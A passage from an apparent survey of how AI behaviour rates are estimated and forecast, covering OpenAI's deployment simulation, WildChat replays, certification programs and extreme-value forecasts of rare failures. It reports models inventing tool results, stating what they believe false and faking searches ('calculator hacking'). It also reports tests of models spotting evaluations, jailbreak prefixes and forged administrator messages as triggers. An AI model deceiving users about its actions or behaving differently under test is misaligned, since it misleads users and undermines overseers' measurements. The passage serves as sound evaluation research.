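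A question that a model gets wrong with every template has a local variance of zero, which makes the model look consistent. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variance over only the questions that the model solved with at least one template.

### Rankings that change from sample to sample

Evaluators often want to know which context is best, so they can use it, or which is worst, so they can fix it. This is harder to establish than an average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 prompts with three small models on two sets of questions. It ranked the prompts on each of five random samples of questions, then checked whether the rankings matched.

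Five samples of 200 MMLU questions ranked the prompts for Qwen2.5-7B similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the ten pairs of samples agreed on the best prompt. For Mistral-7B, the five samples produced five different best prompts. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones were so close together that which came first depended on chance. A ranking can therefore be nearly right overall but unreliable about which context is best. It is probably also unreliable about which is worst when several contexts are almost equally bad.

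Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the prompt's mean score minus a penalty for how much the score varied between samples. On a sample not used to choose the prompts, this rule did better than choosing by the mean in 6 of 18 settings, worse in 4 and the same in 8. This is weak evidence for the rule, because most of the differences were small compared with the variation between samples.

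### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Some of the variation may come from the scoring program rather than the model. Suppose the right answer is B and the program accepts only replies that begin with that letter. The reply "The correct option is B" is correct but scores zero. If some templates encourage full sentences and others encourage single letters, the scores will differ even when the model answers correctly every time.

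*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work arose because fixed scoring rules rejected valid answers. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation across templates was always low and average accuracy rose. Well-designed rules also gave stable scores.

The objection applies to some of the evidence above. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks, which they acknowledged was somewhat strict. Sadrieh's main score measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so it can penalise a correct answer for its wording. The objection applies less well to the results with "may" and "might", because Leidinger and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers, so no program had to extract an answer from a reply. The models they tested are old,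 however, and both claims could be true if newer models are less sensitive and crude scoring exaggerated the sensitivity of older ones.

When a language model is the judge, its instructions are another context that can affect the result. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 differently worded sets of instructions for judging the same responses from four models. Some wordings raised all four models' scores, which wouldn't matter for a comparison, but the ranking changed in 36% of cases. They had chosen models of similar ability, so the ranking was easy to change.

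In a test of conduct, the judge usually reads the context along with the response. It might rate the same reply more harshly after an angry conversation than after a calm one, and the evaluator would then mistake the judge's inconsistency for a difference in the model's behaviour. Having people score a sample of responses from both kinds of conversation would help separate this inconsistency from real differences in behaviour.

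### When the mean is the right number

The mean over real contexts, μ(P), doesn't show how failures are distributed, but multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, which no measure of spread can provide. At a rate of 2.15%, an assistant that handles ten million requests a day will break its operator's rules about 215,000 times a day, whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of conversation. A developer can also compare a predicted mean with the rate observed after release, as OpenAI did with its forecasts.

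Choosing a model by its worst case can increase total harm. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of responses in every context, and another misbehaves in half of its responses in 1% of contexts and never elsewhere. The second model's worst case is 50%, against 2% for the first, but its mean is 0.5%, so it causes a quarter as many failures.

If some failures are more serious than others, the score can measure harm instead of counting incidents. A deleted database might score 1,000 and a rude reply 1. The mean then estimates the average harm per use. This is much harder to estimate than a failure rate, because a few rare contexts may account for most of the total harm, and a sample with no serious failures doesn't show that their rate is zero.

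The argument for the mean relies on harms adding up, so that ten failures for one person are no worse than one failure each for ten people. This is reasonable for small mistakes, but less so if a patchy model always fails the same group of users. The argument also relies on the mix of contexts staying the same. If people discover the one context in ten in which the patchy model always misbehaves, some may create it on purpose. If that context's share of use rose from 10% to 30%, the patchy model's failure rate would triple, while the steady model's would stay at 10%.

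## How well averages predict behaviour rates after release

An evaluator can measure the total error of an averaged score by comparing the score with the behaviour's rate after release. OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, using real conversations as the contexts.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

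1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and drop the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
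5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

The forecast covers all the requests in the sample rather than one fixed text. In the first section's notation, *Q* consists of conversations that people had with the old model, and *P* consists of those they will have with the new one.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from four successive releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were kinds of misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

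The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. The forecasts they report are a second set, which they registered on 20 April after improving the simulation. By then the model had been released, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### Which behaviours became more common

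OpenAI usually tests for disallowed content with challenging prompts, which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. A developer can predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common by checking whether the new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one did. The prompts cover nine of the behaviours, so the three new releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts for 7.

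Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concern extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so every comparison was a tie, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, simulation is right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Still, the ties reveal a weakness of such tests, because a set of prompts on which every model gets a perfect score can't predict a change like the rise in extremist content from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

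In the other 14 cases, where the rates changed less, simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a developer with a single forecast should expect accuracy closer to the overall record, which was 20 of 27 for simulation and 16 of 27 for the challenging prompts.

### How close the rates were

A simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with this error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases), the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

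The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because common and rare behaviours tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using the GPT-5.2 rates as the forecast, which requires no simulation, gives 0.87.

The researchers had registered a formal comparison with this simple baseline. If the grader flags *K* of *N* real responses and the forecast rate was *p*, the loss is:

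loss = −( K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p) ) / N

A forecast's loss is smaller when it made the observed count more probable. Simulation had a smaller loss than the forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly larger. The researchers then considered every way of swapping the two forecasts for some of the behaviours. Simulation did at least as well as it really had in 66% of these arrangements (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it beat the forecast of no change.

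The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
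| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first, second and last rows account for nearly all of the difference in average loss. Simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. But it also predicted that made-up facts would halve and that calculator hacking would almost disappear, when both became more common. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate of this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

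The result also depended on correcting a typing error. The researchers had registered the GPT-5.2 rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. With the wrong figure, the comparison gave p = 0.20. They corrected the figure after seeing the outcomes, even though the correction counted against their own method.

Simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its predictions were closer to the rate after release than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of this difference comes from grouping behaviours by how much they changed, since the old rate is necessarily a poor prediction for behaviours picked because their rates changed.

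Simulation gave better estimates of the rates than the challenging prompts did for 6 of the 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). To estimate rates from the prompts, the researchers had to fit a line for each behaviour that related earlier models' failures on the prompts to those models' rates in use. They had to correct this analysis too after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

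### Prefix error and environment error

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real service does. The researchers call the first prefix error and the second environment error. To separate them, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes the difference in conversations and leaves only the difference in environment. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

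forecast / observed = ( forecast / replay ) × ( replay / observed )

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay gives 12, and the observed rate is 30. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3, which is the product of a factor of 1.2 from the conversations and 2.5 from the environment. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

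The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the responses through different software from the live service, and they have since changed that software. Tools are a harder problem. A model that searches the web during a replay may get different pages from those it would have found on the day, and calculator hacking can only happen if the browser behaves as it does in the service. The formula for total error in the first section applies when the evaluator tests the same system that people will use, so it has no term for errors caused by these differences, and drawing conversations from exactly the right population wouldn't have corrected them.

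OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model in July, gives a median environment error of 1.2 times. This figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations and covers only disallowed content, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.5 for whole forecasts.

Prefix error may also be reducible. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. This weekly variation suggests that the newest conversations make the best contexts, although changes to the service's standing instructions may explain part of it. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the period in which the researchers measured GPT-5.4.

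### Whether the replays looked like tests

The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell replayed conversations from real ones. They compared both with six groups of ordinary tests, including coding and maths problems and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. For the first measure in the table, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. For the other two, a monitor read the model's written reasoning.

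| Measure | Real use | Replays | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The copies recognised ordinary tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When they mistook real use for a test, it was often because a user was trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

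A replay is a real conversation up to the last response, and here the same model wrote that response in both cases, so one would expect a close match. Using replays still removes one source of error by keeping the first bracket of the earlier formula for suspicion close to zero.

### Coding agents

A coding session can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and an unreleased model can't safely run them on live systems. The researchers instead had a second language model invent the results of the commands. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

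When the second model had no extra information, the simulated endings had a realism win rate of 11.6%. The researchers then gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that day, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what it would be if the judge were guessing. However, the simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

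GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in these replays and in the real sessions. This suggests that the environment reproduces real use well, but it isn't a forecast, because both rates came from the same model and the same conversations. OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 before releasing it. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports slightly more misalignment than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor, and warns that sessions by the company's staff differ from outside use.

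### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has had trouble checking them. In April 2026, it still described the method as experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. According to the GPT-5.6 card, by July OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare GPT-5.5's forecasts with the rates in use. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only one of these releases with both a blind forecast and a published outcome.

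The July card also compares GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's simulated rates on the same conversations, so that errors shared by both simulations cancel. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. No other change was statistically significant. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

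Comparing simulations is sensible if the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, but it may not. For example, if a new model relies on search more than the old one did, a badly simulated search tool will distort the new model's rates more.

### Using old public conversations instead

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could replace the logs. They had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final responses for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the responses for 19 behaviours, and compared how often each behaviour occurred with its rate in real use.

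The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The forecasts are precise enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs in one response in 300 from one that occurs in one in 100,000, but not to show whether a rate has doubled.

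For the three models in the main study, predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Conversations with older models can elicit new kinds of failure from a newer one. GPT-5.1 did its calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, although the models that originally answered those users had never done it. The context only has to include a request that triggers the failure, not an earlier example of it.

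Six of the 19 behaviours are especially relevant to agents, including false claims about tools and promises to keep working in the background. Prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others, as expected from WildChat's lack of agent sessions. The real rates came from ChatGPT, which depends on tools much less than coding agents do, so the errors for coding agents could be even larger.

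Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in predicted rates of misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the evidence is often in the reasoning and not in the answer.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four companies. They collected responses from 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appear in a published chart of Petri scores. The ranking of these models by rate of flagged responses had a correlation of 0.973 with their ranking by Petri score, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

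Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well under pressure, in which case an inexpensive test on old conversations provides some evidence about serious risks. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common failures, such as made-up facts and excessive compliance, even though its scenarios aim at rare and serious ones such as deception. In that case both methods measure general quality, and neither ranking is good evidence about the serious failures.

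Release dates might also explain much of the agreement. If newer models do better on both measures, the rankings will match even if the measures have little else in common. Comparing models released at about the same time, or ranking the models on Petri's deception score alone, would help to rule this out.

The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured models trained under the same policies. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also from OpenAI. For the other companies' models, there were no rates from real use to compare with, so the agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either one predicts those rates.

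### Grading, excluded traffic and single responses

The same grader measures both the predicted rate and the rate after release, which makes the comparison fair but can hide the grader's mistakes. If it misses half of all harassment, the two rates can match perfectly and still be half the true rate. In the main study, the researchers reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Removing personal details from conversations can also cause errors. OpenAI suspected that this led the grader to flag made-up facts where there were none, and to do so at different rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

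The forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, software that other companies built on OpenAI's models, and people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded the same conversations from the outcomes, so the match between forecast and outcome doesn't show how well the method would work on the excluded conversations. People may well use temporary chats to ask about more sensitive things.

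When only one response is replayed, the old model has written all the earlier ones. Suppose a new model flatters users slightly more in every reply, and after ten replies some of them become dependent on it. A replay starts from conversations in which this hasn't happened, so it would record ten slightly worse replies and miss the dependence. Encouraging emotional reliance, one of the 20 behaviours, is of this kind. It was forecast at 10.6 per 100,000 and occurred at 32.1, though the study gives no evidence that this caused the gap. In early experiments, replaying several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

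The company that developed the method has also run every test of it so far. Its staff chose the behaviours, graders and conversations, and outsiders can't rerun the main study because the logs are private. Selective reporting is less of a worry because the company published failures, including the null result against the old rates, but these don't show that the method would work as well for another company's users. All the outcomes come from one family of models over seven months, and the researchers warn against assuming the same accuracy when a model gains major new abilities.

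### From one setting to another

Even an accurate forecast applies to a particular service. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make this argument in general form. They write deployed behaviour as a function of three things:

B = f(M, S, C)

*M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding (instructions, memory, tools and user interface), and *C* is the setting, including who the users are and who oversees the system. A test that varies only *M* can't determine *B* unless *S* and *C* stay the same or make no difference.

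Their example is a medical assistant that two hospitals build on the same model. One hospital passes doctors' questions straight to the model, which answers a question about a drug interaction at once. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. A test of the model alone would give both hospitals the same score.

Scaffolding can affect models differently, so a correction measured on one model may not work for another. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four kinds of instructions, in 180 transcripts, and rated from 0 to 2 how well each response helped the user to check it. Explicit instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. With only about 15 transcripts for each combination, the study could have missed small effects, but the difference between these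 two models is too large to be chance. The study measured how well responses supported checking, not misbehaviour, so it supports the general point more than any particular claim about safety.

OpenAI's error analysis found that GPT-5.4 had a very different rate of calculator hacking, a form of misbehaviour, when replaying its own users' conversations in simulation than in the live service. The model and the conversations were the same, so the difference came from what Vishwarupe and colleagues call scaffolding.

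Tests of the model alone are cheap, repeatable and comparable between companies, while every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this but say that evaluators have sacrificed validity for comparability. They propose running all models with the same few kinds of scaffolding and reporting which deployments the results apply to. That would make a claim's limits clear, though a company with a different setup would still have to run its own test. OpenAI likewise added, in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

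Older work on bias suggests that even realistic tasks may not predict one another. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared artificial tests of gender stereotypes with everyday writing tasks, using seven Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM models, now long outdated. In one artificial test, the model read "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to say who "he" was. In another, it continued a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. For the everyday tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, described a product's typical user, and wrote a short text for people learning English.

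They scored bias in three ways: how far the results followed stereotypes, how far they were from an even split between men and women, and how far they leaned towards men overall. The middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased of its family on all three artificial measures. On the everyday tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected on average from picking one of the three models at random. Which model was least biased also varied between the everyday tasks.

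Lum and colleagues tested so few models that they could easily have missed a weak relation between the tests. They also used a single wording for each everyday task and didn't base it on how people phrase such requests, so some of the disagreement between tasks may come from the wording. Still, a developer who had tested only the bedtime stories would have had little basis for choosing a model to write language exercises.

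## What a sample of contexts can say about rare behaviour

According to the OpenAI study described in the previous section, extremist content appeared in about 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 responses in real use. An evaluator who tested 100,000 contexts drawn independently from the same real use would have had a 45% chance of seeing none. At that rate, ten million responses would include about 80 cases.

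### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in a context drawn from *Q*. The probability that it occurs in none of *n* independent contexts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

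| Contexts tested, with no events | 95% upper limit on the rate | Expected events in ten million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

The limit is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. A clean test of 1,000 contexts can't distinguish a behaviour that never occurs from one that will occur 30,000 times in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one expected event in ten million uses, the evaluator would need a clean test of 30 million contexts.

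Contexts cut from the same recorded session don't count as independent samples, and neither do extra responses to the same context. The same is true when calculating the standard error of an average.

When some events do occur, evaluators often use a Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of events or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. For example, ten events in 10,000 contexts give a rate of 0.1% and an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. Over many repeated samples, at least 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate, even when counts are small.

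The "true rate" here is μ(Q), the rate over the distribution that the evaluator sampled, so the interval doesn't allow for representativeness error.

### Certifying a written-down distribution

An evaluator can deal with this limitation by writing the context distribution as a program, drawing contexts from it, and publishing the program with a bound that applies only to that distribution. The evaluator then makes no claim about real use. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such programs, called specifications.

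One of their specifications tests for gender bias by putting random prefixes before a fixed pair of requests. Both requests ask the model to complete a passage about an engineer, who is male in one and female in the other. The program works as follows:

1. Take a known jailbreak (a text meant to make a model ignore its safety training) and split it into separate instructions.
2. Between each instruction and the next, insert extra ones such as "Never include warnings." Each has a fixed probability of appearing, and their order is random.
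3. Put the resulting prefix before both requests and collect the two responses.
4. Have a classifier score the pair 1 if the responses are alike in meaning and 0 if they aren't.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a 1.

Other specifications build conversations from a graph whose nodes are harmful questions, with lines connecting similar ones. The program picks a question at random, moves to a neighbouring one for the next turn, and scores the conversation as safe only if every response was safe. With a small change, the program can choose the next question according to whether the model refused the last one.

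The confidence level is 95% throughout, but the sample size varies. For a set of driving tests, Chaudhary and colleagues drew 200 simulated road scenes per specification and showed them to models that accept images. In one test, the question was whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly for 83.2% of the scenes in clear weather, with an interval from 78% to 88%, but for only 6.0% in heavy rain, with an interval from 3% to 10%. (The first figure can't be quite right as reported, because 83.2% of 200 is 166.4 scenes.)

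The second interval means that, with 95% confidence, the model has a 3% to 10% chance of answering yes to this question about a scene this program generates. The paper calls the result a critical safety risk. But in its example, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor, as a careful driver might. The interval gives an exact bound on how often the model answers yes, but it can't show that yes is the safe answer.

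The choice of score can change a bound just as much. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how often models kept an email address private, using ten privacy specifications with 50 random prefixes each. When they scored one ordinary response per prompt, the bounds for Qwen-3 4B were 94% to 99%. When they used a tool that bounds the probability over every response the model could generate, the average bounds were 52% to 76%.

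The guarantee also requires every run to be independent and to follow the same rules. A language model that acts as judge therefore needs a fresh session for each run, and its developer mustn't update it during the test.

Certification is useful because, if these conditions hold, the claim is true whatever users do. Anyone can rerun the program, or change a line they object to and get a new bound. As with random contexts, the evaluator needs no private conversations and usually no access to the model's internals. The method also allows a fair comparison between two models or two versions of one model.

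Critics can reply that a valid bound over an unrealistic distribution is weak evidence about real use. Suppose an agent never deletes a user's files in 100,000 contexts generated by a program, so the upper limit on its deletion rate is 0.003%. The program matches 99% of real use perfectly but never produces the other 1%. If the agent always deletes files in that 1%, it will do so about 100,000 times in ten million uses, while the limit allows only about 300.

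Supporters can accept this and reply that the certificate never covered the missing 1%. This is a good answer if the distribution matters in itself, for example because it represents a type of jailbreak that people already use, or if the purpose is to check that an update hasn't made a model worse. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether to release a model, because that decision depends on what will happen when people use the model.

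Certification by plain sampling also takes many samples when the behaviour is very rare. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by searching in stages. The method turns random numbers into strings of tokens, uses each string as a whole prompt, and scores the response for a behaviour such as excessive length. It then keeps the prompts with the highest (worst) scores, creates variants that score at or above a threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. Multiplying together the shares of prompts that pass each stage estimates the behaviour's probability under the original distribution. If a tenth pass the first stage, a tenth pass the second, and 30 of the last 100 reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

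Eshra and colleagues estimated probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities varied substantially with the model that supplied the tokens. The researchers say readers should treat the probabilities as reference measures, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in use.

### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

The zero-event bound treats all clean contexts alike, although the model may have come much closer to misbehaving in some than in others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that the test was too small to show. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. An evaluator can estimate this by sampling many responses to the same query or, if the behaviour is one exact sentence, compute it directly from the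 model's token probabilities.

The forecast has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with *p*.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of *S*, the share of queries that score higher: log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point, −(log n + b)/a, is the forecast for the highest score among *n* queries. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of *b* reversed.)
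5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. They support the choice with an analogy to how models improve with more training and the fit to their data.

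Suppose an evaluator has tested 1,000 queries. The tenth highest elicitation probability, at roughly the one-in-100 level, is 10⁻⁴, and the highest, at roughly the one-in-1,000 level, is 10⁻³. A real fit would use all ten points, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. On a straight line, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, so it would be 2.25 at 10,000 queries, 1.69 at 100,000 and 1.27 at 1 million.

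| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | Forecast |

With one response per query, this test would probably have shown no failures, and the evaluator could have concluded only that the rate was below 0.3%. The forecast also lets the evaluator estimate that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about one time in 50.

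The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold and of the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

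Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models that are now several generations old. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries that tried to obtain instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries, drawing some queries more than once to reach that number.

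In a second experiment, the fixed text was a multiple-choice question, such as whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown. The context was one of about 100,000 system prompts for different kinds of assistant. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

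| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but this is usually a small difference in absolute terms because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny. The average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A smaller and more realistic test checked whole responses sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku for a key ingredient or step. The average error there was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5.

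The error for misaligned answers is small partly because some cases were easy, in that the evaluation set already contained a system prompt that made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Without those cases, the error rises to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve.

No test covered a real deployment, which may involve billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they could check it only up to the number of queries they had the resources to generate.

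Sampling responses also takes many samples when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with importance weighting. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but it requires access to the model's weights.

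Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who holds a text fixed could therefore miss a serious failure that a slight rewording would reveal, however many contexts the test includes.

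They then used 30% of the reworded queries to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But they split the queries at random, so both parts contained rewordings of the same questions. The result doesn't show that the method works for new kinds of question.

### When a kind of context is missing

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing the evaluation set from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users apply it in new settings.

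Even if the distribution is the same, the evaluation set may by chance contain none of a rare kind of context. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this problem. If the rare kind makes up a share ε of all contexts, the probability that it is absent from *m* evaluation contexts but present among *n* deployment contexts is:

(1 − ε)ᵐ × (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

In the worked example, suppose that one context in 10,000 includes a forged message from an administrator, and that such a message triggers the behaviour half the time. With 1,000 contexts in evaluation and 100,000 in deployment, there is a 90% chance that forged messages appear in deployment but not in the evaluation set. In that case, the forecast for the worst case is still 0.021, while the true value is about 0.5. About ten of the 100,000 deployment contexts would contain a forged message, leading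 to about five failures.

If the evaluator's source never produces forged messages, ε is zero for the evaluation set, and testing more contexts from that source can't help. A better curve wouldn't help either if the model's behaviour in ordinary contexts carries no information about how it responds to forged messages. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any chosen amount in their highest scores, provided the deployment is large enough.

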